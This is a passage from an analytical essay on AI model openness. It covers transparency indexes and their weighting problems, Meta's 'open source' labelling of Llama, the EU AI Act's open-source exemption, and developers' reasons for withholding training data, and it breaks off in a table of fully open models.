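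A company's customers may affect its openness more. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, reports that the four companies that mainly sell to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing the resources used to build their models. This may be because business customers ask harder questions before they buy, but four companies are too few to establish that.

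Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The compute indicators cover the amount used in the final run, the total including experiments, the hardware, the duration and the energy. Outsiders need several of these figures to estimate what a rebuild would cost. Some companies had become less open about compute. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

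The Open Data Institute (ODI) in London found a similar pattern with an index that covers only data. It assessed 22 models on seven dimensions, including where the data came from and whether anyone had checked it for copyrighted material, and rated only five providers highly.

The worst result for science was on contamination, the overlap between a model's training data and the tests used to show what it can do. Wan and colleagues found that no company, not even IBM, adequately measured and disclosed this overlap. Companies publish many test scores, but often without enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

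If Alibaba had published how much Qwen2.5-Math's training data overlapped with MATH-500, researchers trying to explain the effect of random rewards would have known from the start how many of the test problems were in the training data.

### Why the average fell from 58 to 41

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues conclude that earlier progress has deteriorated. This is partly right, but three things besides the companies' conduct changed between the 2024 and 2025 editions.

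The list of indicators stayed the same for the first two years. For 2025, the team added new subjects, such as how companies acquire data, merged some old indicators and made several others stricter. For example, a company could previously earn points for describing its model's risks in general terms, but now it must name the specific risks it considered. A company could therefore lose points in 2025 even if it disclosed the same information as the year before.

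The set of companies scored also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney were new in 2025 and scored 26, 32, 14 and 14. Without them, the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the 17-point fall. Several companies from 2024 also dropped out, which makes the two averages even harder to compare.

Finally, the share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report about their practices fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The team had to gather the information itself for six companies, with some help from an AI agent. Companies that write their own reports tend to score higher, because they can publish facts that nobody would otherwise find. This also inflated the rise in scores from 2023 to 2024, when the index first asked for reports and companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

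Refusing to cooperate is a change in conduct, and some of the falls are too large to dismiss. Mistral lost 37 points and Meta lost 29, while Amazon lost only 2 and IBM and Writer improved under the same new rules. The scores are good evidence that Meta and Mistral became less transparent compared with other companies, but weak evidence of how much the whole industry changed. Scoring the 2025 disclosures against the 2024 indicators would measure that change much better.

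The index's page lists no edition after the one of December 2025.

### Mozilla's count of sixteen releases

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the "data recipe" that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

The Initiative maintains two definitions, one for software and one for AI, and Mozilla's page mixes them up. Beneath the finding, the page lists the ten points of the Open Source Definition for software, such as free redistribution and no discrimination against fields of endeavour. None of the ten mentions training data. The requirement for data information comes from the AI definition, so Mozilla presumably meant that one. But readers cannot tell from the ten points how Mozilla decided whether a description of the data was good enough.

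The finding itself is plausible. RedMonk, a software industry analyst firm, classified 40 models with available weights and also found that none qualified as open-source AI, although half had licences approved by the Open Source Initiative. The Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* notes that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have approved licences, but that this does not mean they meet the Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

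Both counts cover prominent models, so they show at most that the best-known and most used open models rarely come with their training data, or even an adequate description of it. Some developers do publish their data. Mozilla's introduction praises a Swiss model whose makers released the weights, data and training code, and RedMonk names OLMo and Pythia, both outside its sample, as models released with the same materials.

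### Publishing a component and making it work

All these systems mainly check whether a developer has published something. The European index links each mark to evidence, usually a repository or a paper. Its rules for training code require only that the code be available for inspection, so code that fails to run could satisfy them.

Some criteria come closer to testing reproducibility. Wan and colleagues, for instance, ask whether a company has published the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat its evaluations. But someone can answer this question by reading the files without running them.

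Scoring models from their documentation is a reasonable choice for a small team, because checking that Olmo's training code works at full scale would cost millions of dollars, while reading its documentation takes perhaps a day. A high score is therefore a sign that researchers can try to reproduce a model, not evidence that anyone has succeeded.

A low score can also understate what people can do with a model. R1 earned a third of the available marks, but someone re-evaluating it has nearly everything they would have with Olmo. Someone who wants to search the pretraining data for a test question gets nothing from R1, and a single total doesn't show the difference between these two uses.

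Totals also depend on how much each dimension counts. Suppose Model A's developer publishes the weights, a good model card and a full account of the architecture, but no data or training code. The model's preprint and peer-reviewed paper leave out the data, and only the weights have an open-source licence. Model A scores 5.5 out of 12 under the European index's rules. Model B's developer publishes the weights, all the data and the training code, but documents nothing and uses a restrictive licence, so Model B scores 5.

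Model A ranks higher, although only Model B can be retrained from its original materials. If the two data dimensions and the training code counted three times as much, Model A would still have 5.5 points and Model B would have 11, out of a maximum of 18. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse acknowledge that other weights would suit other purposes and expect companies to argue that the easiest dimensions should count most.

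Equal weights also don't give every dimension equal influence, because some dimensions depend on others. A developer that publishes no training code automatically loses the mark for documenting it. One that keeps all its data private loses two marks for data and usually a third for the datasheet. These overlaps happen to give data and code more influence, which suits researchers who want to retrain a model, but the scheme includes no rationale for the resulting weights.

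Another way to test the scoring systems is to compare their results. The transparency index gave IBM 95 points, AI21 Labs 66 and DeepSeek 32. The European index ranks DeepSeek's R1 66th, IBM's Granite 71st and AI21's Jamba 87th, which moves DeepSeek from last of the three to first. The difference between 66th and 71st may be only half a point, and the two indexes assessed different versions at different times. DeepSeek's higher place may also reflect what each index rewards. According to RedMonk, IBM publishes detailed accounts of how it trains its models but not the code. Such accounts earn many points in the transparency index, while the European index gives most of its marks for releasing the materials themselves.

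Other disagreements look more like errors. RedMonk credits DeepSeek with publishing code for reinforcement learning, but the European index found no code in the repository for DeepSeek's R1. The Open Source Initiative's volunteers passed CrystalCoder, a model by the research group LLM360, but the European index ranks LLM360's Crystal 111th out of 123. If CrystalCoder and Crystal are the same model family, at least one of the assessments is probably incomplete. The European index publishes its evidence and accepts corrections.

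Keeping the parts of a score separate avoids some of these problems. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, plots the availability of models against the transparency of their developers. Its *Openness Index V1.0* gives Olmo 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b the same top mark for the licence on their weights, but gives gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V3.2 zero for disclosure of their pretraining data. Totals alone would not show that models which are equally free to use can differ greatly in how far they can be studied.

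A participant in the Open Source Initiative forum thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* objected to grading openness by degree and suggested adding a final column to the 2024 survey to show whether each model passes the Initiative's definition. Someone from the survey's side replied that the column would be easy to add, but that researchers and teachers also need to know which models are more open than others.

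None of these systems tests whether its scores predict successful reproduction. Researchers could test this by choosing small models with high and low scores, having several teams try to rebuild each one on the same budget, and recording which teams succeed. The results would also show which missing components hinder reproduction most, and so which dimensions deserve the most weight.

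## How partial releases earn reputation and legal relief

An index can record that a model's training data is missing, but the developer may still benefit from calling the model open. Critics say that companies call partial releases open or open source, outsiders do not check, and journalists and officials repeat the description. In the critics' account, the companies then gain users, research built on their models, recruits or influence over policy. It is well documented that companies use the label this way and that journalists and officials repeat it, but there is little evidence of how much the label contributes to the benefits.

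### How the label spreads

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse collected the language companies used to launch their models. Falcon's developer called it the "top-ranked open-source AI model", Mistral said it had the best open-source models, and Meta described both Llama 2 and Llama 3 as the next generation of its open-source language model.

Anyone can open a model's repository and see within minutes that it contains no training data, or read the licence and find a restriction, so the critics who say outsiders cannot easily check the label overstate the second step. Checking whether published data and code produced the weights is expensive, but it is only an issue when a developer publishes the data and code. The difficulty of judging whether a description of the data is good enough falls in between, as the Open Source Initiative's volunteer reviewers found. A typical open-weight model probably keeps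 the label because few people check.

For the third step, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse cite headlines in Wired and Fortune that called Llama 3 open source. They say the mainstream press repeated Meta's claim almost without exception, but give examples rather than a count.

Coverage in 2026 was more mixed. When Meta released a small model called Muse Glimmer in August, SiliconANGLE's headline, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), used "open-source", while Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) used "open-weight". In October Meta called a larger model "open-weight", and so did SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026). Journalists may be following the wording of the announcement. If so, a company that chooses its words carefully will usually get accurate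 coverage.

Officials also use the words loosely. The White House's AI action plan of July 2025 grouped open-source and open-weight models together as models that developers make freely available for anyone to download and modify. This does not show that company marketing was the reason the plan failed to distinguish between them.

### What companies might gain

| Possible benefit | Evidence that companies seek or receive it | Evidence still missing |
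|---|---|---|
| Users | Meta reported a billion downloads of Llama by March 2025 | How many people would have downloaded the same weights under another label |
| Improvements by outsiders | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that wider use would help make Llama better | How much outside work improved Meta's own models |
| Recruits | Zuckerberg told investors in February 2024 that open source helped Meta hire the best people | Hiring figures, or surveys of the people hired |
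| Influence over policy | Companies publish essays and letters asking governments to favour open models | A law or decision that changed as a result |

*A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) quotes an interview in which Zuckerberg compared the process of improving Llama to a flywheel that spins faster as more people use the model. Linåker and colleagues also mention a leaked memo in which Google developers urged the company to "own the ecosystem" by letting open source work for it. They call such evidence largely anecdotal.

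In interviews, 17 developers from 14 projects gave a wide range of motives, including open science, wider access to AI, regional technology industries and support for neglected languages. Interviews are a reasonable way to find out which motives exist, but people may prefer to mention the admirable ones, and 14 projects are too few to show how common each motive is.

Linåker and colleagues also cite a finding that 1% of the models on Hugging Face, or about 20,000 of almost two million, account for 99% of downloads. Meta may benefit from calling its models open, but most developers who do the same therefore get hardly any users from it.

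Researchers could measure the label's effect by showing developers, journalists or job applicants the same release labelled "open source", "open weight" or neither. They could then ask whether they would use the model, how they would describe it, or how much they would like to work for the company. Comparing real releases is much less informative, because models with different labels also differ in quality, size, price and date.

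Liesenfeld and Dingemanse also argue that if large companies can get credit for openness while releasing little, small projects that publish everything will find it harder to attract funding. This is plausible but untested, and testing it would require records of which projects funders supported and which they turned down.

### Openness as a corporate strategy

In *Open (For Business)*, Widder, West and Whittaker (2023) made the best-known case that openness serves large companies. They found that companies call very different systems "open", from some that offer little transparency to a few that outsiders can inspect, reuse and extend. They also found that companies often use the word more as marketing than as a technical description.

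Their main argument is about the power of the few companies that have the data, skilled labour, software and enormous number of chips needed to build a large model from scratch. Other people can build on a published model, but they often use the publisher's tools and rent computing power from the same small group of companies. The clearest example is PyTorch, the standard program for building neural networks, which Meta created. Meta's own systems use PyTorch, so the company can easily adopt improvements that outsiders write, and many new engineers already know how to use Meta's tools when they arrive.

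Widder, West and Whittaker also argue that companies use the rhetoric of openness to influence regulation. They rely on public statements, company history and an analysis of what it takes to build AI. These sources provide good evidence that a company could benefit, and sometimes that it expected to, but they cannot establish how large the benefit was.

This criticism differs from the complaint about reproducibility. If Meta published every document used to train Llama, researchers could search them for test questions, but Meta would still have its advantage in chips. Widder, West and Whittaker accept this and conclude that even the most open systems do not by themselves create competition or democratic control. A company can also benefit honestly from openness. PyTorch is still open even though Meta gains from it.

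### Meta's claims for Llama

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and called it open source. The licence allowed most commercial use, but a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users needed a separate agreement with Meta. It also barred a list of uses and banned using Llama's output to improve other language models.

Within days of Llama 2's release, Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative objected that it was not open source. He welcomed the release but pointed out that the long-standing definition of open-source software forbids discrimination against particular users or fields of activity. The Initiative did not yet have a definition of open-source AI, and Llama 2 would have failed the software definition even if Meta had published all of its training data.

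The statement "Llama is not open source" can be a complaint about the 700-million-user limit or about the missing training data. The limit matters to Meta's largest competitors but hardly at all to a university. Some researchers care a great deal about the missing data, though it matters little to a company that only wants to run the model. The software company guide *Llama Mistral DeepSeek and Qwen Licence Terms Compared for Commercial Use*, from SoftwareSeni, reports Maffulli's concern that businesses assume a model is open and then find they are bound by terms they never read.

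Meta knew about the objection and still called Llama 3 open source in April 2024. When the Initiative published its AI definition that October, a Meta spokesperson told The Verge that there was no single definition of open-source AI and that the older definitions did not cover the complexity of modern models. This is a fair reply to the complaint about data, which people within the open-source movement still argue about, but a poor reply to the complaint about the licence, because a model's complexity has no bearing on whether its licence may exclude certain users.

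Llama is therefore the strongest case of open-washing among the large developers, at least on licensing. Meta made a specific claim and repeated it after the recognised custodian of the term objected publicly. The benefits are harder to attribute to the claim, because Llama 2 was also a capable model that companies could use for free, and many of them would presumably have downloaded it under any name.

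### Meta's release policy in 2026

By late 2026 Meta published some models and kept others closed:

| Release | Weights | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark, April | Closed at launch | None for downloading |
| Muse Glimmer, August | Public | Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence |
| Muse Spark 1.3, September | Undecided at launch | None for downloading |
| Muse Wonder, October | Closed | None for downloading |
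| Muse Spark Open, October | Public | Meta's own licence, with limits on hosting and use |

Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion weights and can run on a personal computer, came out on the same day as a long essay by Zuckerberg in favour of open source. According to *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026), he warned against letting a few companies, governments or individuals control advanced AI. He also asked American authorities to reconsider their hostility to distillation. Reuters reported that he wanted lower barriers for open-source models in the United States. Meta was clearly using the release to draw attention to its policy requests.

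Less than a month later Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, its most capable model at the time. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta had not decided whether to publish the model's weights, but still intended to publish those of version 1.2. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reported that in October Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the company usually keeps its most advanced technology closed for reasons of security and performance, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives. Kitson contrasts this with Zuckerberg's recent suggestion that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret.

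Muse Spark Open is a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. Meta announced the model's weights, instructions for running and fine-tuning it, and a report on how the company had evaluated it in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Meta did not announce a release of the training data or the original training code.

Meta published some compute optimisations for running the model. Its kernels made individual operations 1.03 to 3.95 times as fast, though on one AMD chip the whole system ran only 3% faster. The kernels can help people re-evaluate or use the model, but researchers could not learn from them how Meta trained it.

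The licence is free for developers who adapt the model or include it in their own software. Riley reports that a company needs a separate agreement if it sells the model as a hosted service and has had more than $20 million in gross revenue over 12 months. A company with $25 million in annual revenue could therefore use the model inside its accounting software for free, but would have to negotiate with Meta to sell hosted access to it.

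The licence also forbids military and critical-infrastructure uses, and requires products built on the model to display the words "Built with Muse Spark Open". The display requirement is unusually direct evidence of how a release can bring reputation, because every developer who complies advertises Meta's model, whether or not anyone mistakes it for open-source AI.

Meta described Muse Spark Open more accurately than Llama 2, announcing it as an "open-weight" model with limited terms. The charge of open-washing that applies to Llama 2 does not apply to this release, even though researchers still have no training data and Meta's transparency score fell in 2025.

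### The July 2026 letter on open weights

On 24 July 2026 a group of technology companies, which Fortune (2026) described as led by NVIDIA and Microsoft, asked American policymakers to support open-weight models. Their original statement, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, had 25 signatories, including Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla, Palantir and the Linux Foundation. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted, both mostly offer closed models. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which has the full text and list.

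The signatories included EleutherAI, which released Pythia, but not Anthropic or the Allen Institute for AI. The Allen Institute publishes the data and code for Olmo, so a missing name is not good evidence that an organisation opposes openness.

The signatories define open-weight models as ones that anyone can download, inspect, modify and run on their own computers. They argue that such models cost less, increase competition and free customers from depending on one supplier. Weights alone can provide all these benefits. The signatories admit that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

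The letter's argument about transparency is weaker. Its signatories begin with the history of open-source software, which people could study and improve because they had the source code, and later suggest that open weights can make AI safer in the same way. Outsiders with the weights can test a model's behaviour and find weaknesses, but they cannot search the training data for the cause. The signatories do not mention this difference, though they do ask governments to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, which would help.

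The signatories use the accurate term and never promise that anyone could retrain the models, so the letter is not open-washing in the ordinary sense. They do borrow some of the good reputation of open-source software for a product that offers less to study. Readers who know what weights are will not be misled, but it is unclear how many legislators know this.

Many signatories have a commercial interest in the policy. NVIDIA sells the chips that run open models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, and Together AI, Fireworks and Baseten all host Muse Spark Open. This is a reason to examine their arguments carefully, but it does not make them wrong.

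In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, interprets the letter as an attempt to head off a ban or limits on open weights in the United States. The letter's warning against "premature restrictions on open models" supports his interpretation. The letter and Zuckerberg's essay are good evidence that companies seek policy influence through openness, but not that they have obtained it.

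### Confusion, revenue and real benefits

Some mislabelling may be careless. Toscano studied a sample of models tagged as open in 2025 and found that nearly 60% had no licence. Without one, users generally have no clear permission to copy or modify a model, even if it is tagged as open. Adding a licence takes a few minutes, so a company that wanted the benefits of openness on false pretences would be unlikely to forget it. Most of these developers were probably confused, in a hurry or unaware that they needed a licence.

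Confusion is a more plausible explanation for mislabelling by an individual who uploads a model than by a large company with lawyers. A few models receive nearly all the downloads, so a count that weights every model equally mostly describes models that almost nobody downloads. Confusion could therefore explain most cases of mislabelling but very few of the important ones. It cannot explain why Meta used "open source" after the Open Source Initiative objected, though Meta may sincerely have disagreed about who gets to define the term.

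Another reason for doubt is that open models earn little money. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that open models handled about 20% of the tokens in requests sent through OpenRouter, while closed models cost about six times as much on average. At those prices, open models would earn about 4% of the revenue, or 20 / (20 + 80 × 6).

If the label persuaded customers to pay, this share should be larger. But Meta earns its money from advertising and has said that selling access to models is not its business, so low revenue is weak evidence against benefits such as recruitment and influence. The figure also leaves out everyone who downloads the weights and runs them privately, and private use is one of the main reasons to want the weights.

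Users may also adopt open-weight models simply because the weights are useful. The label adds nothing for people like the members of r/LocalLLaMA, who already know what is missing. This is the most serious problem for the reputational theory, because useful weights and a misleading label would both increase downloads.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about how people react to the terms "open weight" and "open source". If people want only the weights, they should react to both terms in the same way. If the label matters, journalists, legislators and job applicants should respond more warmly to "open source", and the label should influence experienced developers least.

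### Judging the claim instead of the motive

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse write that many providers "seek to evade scientific, legal and regulatory scrutiny" by withholding information about training. Withholding the data does reduce scrutiny, but a company may also have commercial or legal reasons for doing it, and outsiders usually cannot tell which reasons apply.

Critics can avoid guessing by comparing the words a company used, and what those words mean to its audience, with what the release contains.

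Meta called Llama 2 "open source", a term that had a settled meaning for software licences, but the model's licence broke two of the rules that define the term. That is enough to accuse Meta of open-washing, whether or not it intended to mislead people. Meta called Muse Spark Open "open-weight" and published the weights under terms it described as limited, so that claim was true.

Muse Glimmer is a less clear case. It has an open-source licence, but it would also need to include the training code and detailed information about the data to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. A headline that calls it an "open-source model" could mean either, so a critic should check which one the company claimed before accusing it of open-washing.

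This approach lets a company escape the charge of open-washing by changing one word and publishing nothing more. Researchers can learn from an accurate label what they will be unable to do, and critics can still argue that the company should release more or criticise it for what its documents show. The charge doesn't require evidence of intent, but an internal email revealing that executives chose the term "open source" to mislead legislators would provide such evidence and make the case worse.

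### What the EU AI Act exempts

The European Union's AI Act gives the open-source label legal consequences. Article 53 sets out duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into other companies' products. Article 53(2) exempts providers of certain open-source models from two of these duties, and Article 54 contains a similar exemption for providers based outside the Union. Models with "systemic risk" do not qualify for either exemption.

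| Duty | Ordinary model | Qualifying open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
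| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |

The technical documentation covers much of what a researcher would like to know, including the training method, the main design choices, where the data came from, how the developer cleaned and filtered it, and how much computing power and energy the training used. But developers give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, not to the public.

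This weakens the argument that the exemption helps companies escape scientific scrutiny, which Liesenfeld and Dingemanse made about a draft of the law in early 2024. Developers of closed models have to prepare the documentation, but outside scientists don't get to read it. The exemption mostly reduces what regulators and business customers learn, though customers still get part of the information because exempt developers have to publish the model's architecture and explain how to use it.

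The exemption also excludes the most powerful models, which the Act classifies as having systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, although a provider can contest this and the Commission can add smaller models. By the formula *C* = 6*ND*, training the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights and 15.6 trillion tokens, took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, nearly four times the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its weights per token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a third of the threshold.

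Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion weights per token and would pass the threshold if trained on about 40 trillion tokens. Meta did not give the number of training tokens when it announced the model. Constantin argues that the exemption applies only to models below the frontier, and these figures broadly support that.

### Which licences qualify

The Act leaves "free and open-source licence" partly open to interpretation. The European Commission explained its reading in *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, 2025).

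The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model without payment. It may require them to credit the developer or to share modified versions on similar terms. The Commission gives examples of terms that disqualify a model:

- a limit to research or non-commercial use
- a ban on distributing the model or its parts
- restrictions that begin above a certain number of users
- a requirement to buy a separate commercial licence for some uses

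The developer also must not make money from access to the model in other ways. It would lose the exemption if it gave the model to universities but charged businesses, or, in most cases, if it required users to hand over personal data in return for access. Finally, it must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and how to use it.

The Commission rules out restrictions like Llama's 700-million-user limit. From September 2024, Meta also refused to license Llama's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to people and companies based in the EU. Meta does not seem to have gained an exemption under Article 53(2) by calling Llama open source.

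Muse Spark Open seems to fail for similar reasons. Kitson's article presents the model as benefiting from the exemption, but large hosting companies need a separate agreement, which would probably disqualify it even if the Commission accepted the ban on military uses. Muse Glimmer has a much better claim because its Apache licence contains no such limits, and a model with 30 billion weights would need about 56 trillion training tokens to pass the computing threshold.

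The guidelines therefore remove the legal incentive for one form of open-washing, since a company gets no relief for calling a restricted licence open source, but they don't address withheld training data.

### Why the training data can stay private

The exemption in Article 53(2) requires little that would help others reproduce a model. DeepSeek-R1 appears to meet all its conditions, although DeepSeek withheld the training data and most of the training code. The company published the weights under the MIT licence, which has almost no conditions, and described the architecture and how to run the model.

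In the Act's introductory text, the legislators acknowledge that releasing a model under an open-source licence may reveal little about its training data or about compliance with copyright law. They give this as their reason for keeping the copyright policy and the training-content summary compulsory for open-source models. They treated openness as access to the model and dealt with the data separately.

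This arrangement is defensible if the purpose is to help European companies build products, since they mostly need the weights and permission to use them. It is harder to defend as support for research, which the Act also gives as a reason for favouring open models. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse warned in 2024 that if everything depended on the licence, a company could release the least understandable part of its system under an approved licence and still get the benefits. They compared this with fair-trade coffee, where large companies joined a movement of small farmers and then helped to weaken its standards. The final rules allow what they described, and no company had to weaken them afterwards because they never included a condition that would prevent it.

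The public summary fills only a small part of the gap. Under the Commission's template, developers name the large public datasets they used and describe licensed data, user data and AI-generated data. For web pages, a large company must list the 10% of domains from which it took the most content. Developers report the total amount of text in one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more.

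The middle band covers a 10,000-fold range, so it would include both Olmo 3's training mix of 5.9 trillion tokens and a dataset of 2 billion. Someone trying to rebuild the model would learn more from Meta's 2023 description of LLaMA's data, which at least gave the share of each source. Researchers checking whether Qwen was trained on MATH-500 would probably learn nothing from the summary, because a set of 500 problems is too small to need its own entry. The summary should be more useful to publishers, who can check whether their websites are listed.

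Every provider has to publish this summary, so a company can't avoid it by calling its model open. Developers of closed models don't have to release their training data either. The law offers modest benefits for open-source licences and requires almost nothing that would let scientists retrain a model, open or closed.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Providers of models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to publish their summaries, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. This later deadline covers Llama 2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1. The Muse models were released too late to qualify, so Meta has to publish summaries for any it offers in the EU, including Glimmer.

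The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Kitson, writing in October 2026, describes this power but reports no case of the Commission using it over an open-source claim. Meta has refused to sign the Commission's voluntary code of practice, which providers can use to show that they comply with the Act, but it is still bound by the Act.

The Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025, mainly to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems, but did not propose changing Article 53(2). Constantin and Kitson still described the exemption and its limit for systemic risk in the same way in autumn 2026.

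The value of the relief is also uncertain. A company that spends millions of dollars on training probably has most of the technical documentation already, because its own engineers need it. The exemption may matter more to a university or a small company with no legal department. Researchers could estimate the time saved by asking providers of similar size how many hours they spend on the documentation, then comparing those that claim the exemption with those that do not.

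## Why developers withhold data and what fully open projects show

Since the law requires so little, developers mostly decide for themselves what to disclose about their training data. They and their defenders give six main reasons for keeping it private. A good reason to withhold the text may be a poor reason to withhold the list of sources, the filtering code or the training settings, so each part needs its own answer:

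| Reason | The text | The list of sources | The filtering code | The training settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Often good | Good mainly for avoiding lawsuits | None | None |
| Contracts with suppliers | Good for that supplier's text | Good only if the contract is secret | None | None |
| Privacy | Good for private records and conversations | Weak | None | None |
| Misuse | Good for a small hazardous part | Good for links to illegal material | Weak | Weak |
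| Hosting cost | Weak for text, better for video | None | None | None |
| Competition | Good | Good | Good | Good |

### Copyright

Publishing a dataset means distributing copies of everything in it. Even where the law lets a developer train on a book, it may not let the developer distribute copies of the book. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) adds that unclear copyright status, complicated licences and differences between countries make sharing data risky.

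Publishing a list of training sources can help someone sue the developer, even though the list contains none of the text itself. Meta's 2023 paper on LLaMA listed Books3, a collection of pirated books, in the training data. That July, Richard Kadrey and two other writers cited the paper when they sued Meta. Eleven days later, Meta published Llama 2 without a list of sources. The timing proves little, because Meta must have written most of the Llama 2 paper before the lawsuit. An internal email that later became public in the case is better evidence, because in it a Meta manager discussed training on LibGen, a large pirate library, and proposed not disclosing it.

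Two federal judges in California ruled on training AI models on copyrighted books in June 2025. One sided with Meta because the authors suing it had not produced enough evidence that the training harmed the market for their books. The other, in a case against Anthropic, held that training on books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

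These cases suggest that publishing a list of sources is most dangerous to a developer that obtained some of its copies illegally. Withholding the list may not protect such a developer for long, because a court can order it to disclose the information. Copyright also gives developers no reason to withhold a learning rate or a filter that removes long lines of code, since neither contains any of the works used for training.

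Some projects reduce the problem by choosing their data differently. Lin and colleagues mention Comma, a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text. The Swiss team behind Apertus applied websites' recent crawling permissions to older copies of their pages (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). If a newspaper blocked AI crawlers in 2025, the team would also remove its articles from a 2015 snapshot of the web. This makes complaints less likely but doesn't settle the legal question, because a website that hasn't opted out hasn't necessarily given permission.

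### Contracts, privacy, misuse and hosting

A contract with a publisher may forbid a developer from sharing the publisher's articles. It doesn't cover the rest of the training data, and the publisher's name is often public. OpenAI, for example, announced its deals with the Associated Press and News Corp.

Developers may also withhold data to hide a breach of contract. Tan and colleagues point out that OpenAI's terms prohibit customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models. A developer that broke this rule would have a strong motive to hide its synthetic training data, though not a justification.

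Privacy is a strong reason to withhold medical records or users' conversations. It is a weaker reason to withhold public web pages, although gathering scattered personal details into one file makes them easier to find. According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* page, the project removes personal information and uses methods that discourage memorisation.

A developer that withholds private text can still expose some of it by publishing the weights. Someone could try to recover private documents with the method Wu and colleagues used on MATH-500 problems. A developer that cites privacy should therefore test the weights for memorised text before releasing them.

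In its GPT-4 report of March 2023, OpenAI withheld the model's size, data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". GPT-4 was a closed model, but once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone who wants to misuse it already has the most useful part, and knowing the learning rate would hardly help them.

Some training data is itself dangerous or illegal. LAION, a German non-profit, published a dataset of links to more than five billion captioned images. In December 2023, Stanford researchers found that over a thousand of the links led to images of child sexual abuse. LAION took the dataset down and released a cleaned version the following year. Publishing the links had made the images easier to find, but it had also allowed outsiders to discover images that might have gone unnoticed in a private dataset, and to get them removed.

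Hosting is the weakest of the six reasons for withholding data, at least for text. At a typical cloud price of $23 per terabyte per month, storing the 24 terabytes of Olmo 3's training mix would cost about $550 a month, and sending someone a full copy might cost another $2,000. Both are small compared with the $2.75 million that the training would cost. Tan and colleagues note that volunteers can struggle to download and store large datasets, especially ones with images and video, but that isn't a reason to withhold the data from people who can handle it.

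### Competition

Competition is the only one of the six reasons that applies to the data, sources, code and settings alike. It is therefore the only one that can explain why many open-weight developers withhold at least some of their code and settings along with their data. Some of these developers, however, may just not want to spend weeks tidying up internal code for release.

Data curation is expensive. The Olmo team trained many small models to choose the proportions of its data mix, which rivals can now copy for free. A company that hopes to sell access to its model has an interest in keeping rivals from copying its mix.

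But the advantage may not last long. ByteDance's team matched DeepSeek's experiment on Qwen within about two months, without knowing DeepSeek's clipping settings. DeepSeek published many of its missing settings that September, eight months after releasing R1. Other companies could also publish their settings and filtering code a year after releasing each model, when rivals would gain less from them but researchers would still find them useful.

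Companies are entitled to trade secrets, and a company that says it is protecting them is at least being candid. One that cites user privacy as its reason for not publishing its deduplication code deserves more scepticism.

### OLMo, Apertus, SmolLM3 and Marin

Fully open projects show which of these obstacles developers can overcome. The following figures are for the largest or best-known model from each release:

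| Model | Date | Weights | Training tokens | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | July 2025 | 3 billion | 11.2 trillion | About 141,000 (estimate) |
| Apertus | September 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | About 6 million |
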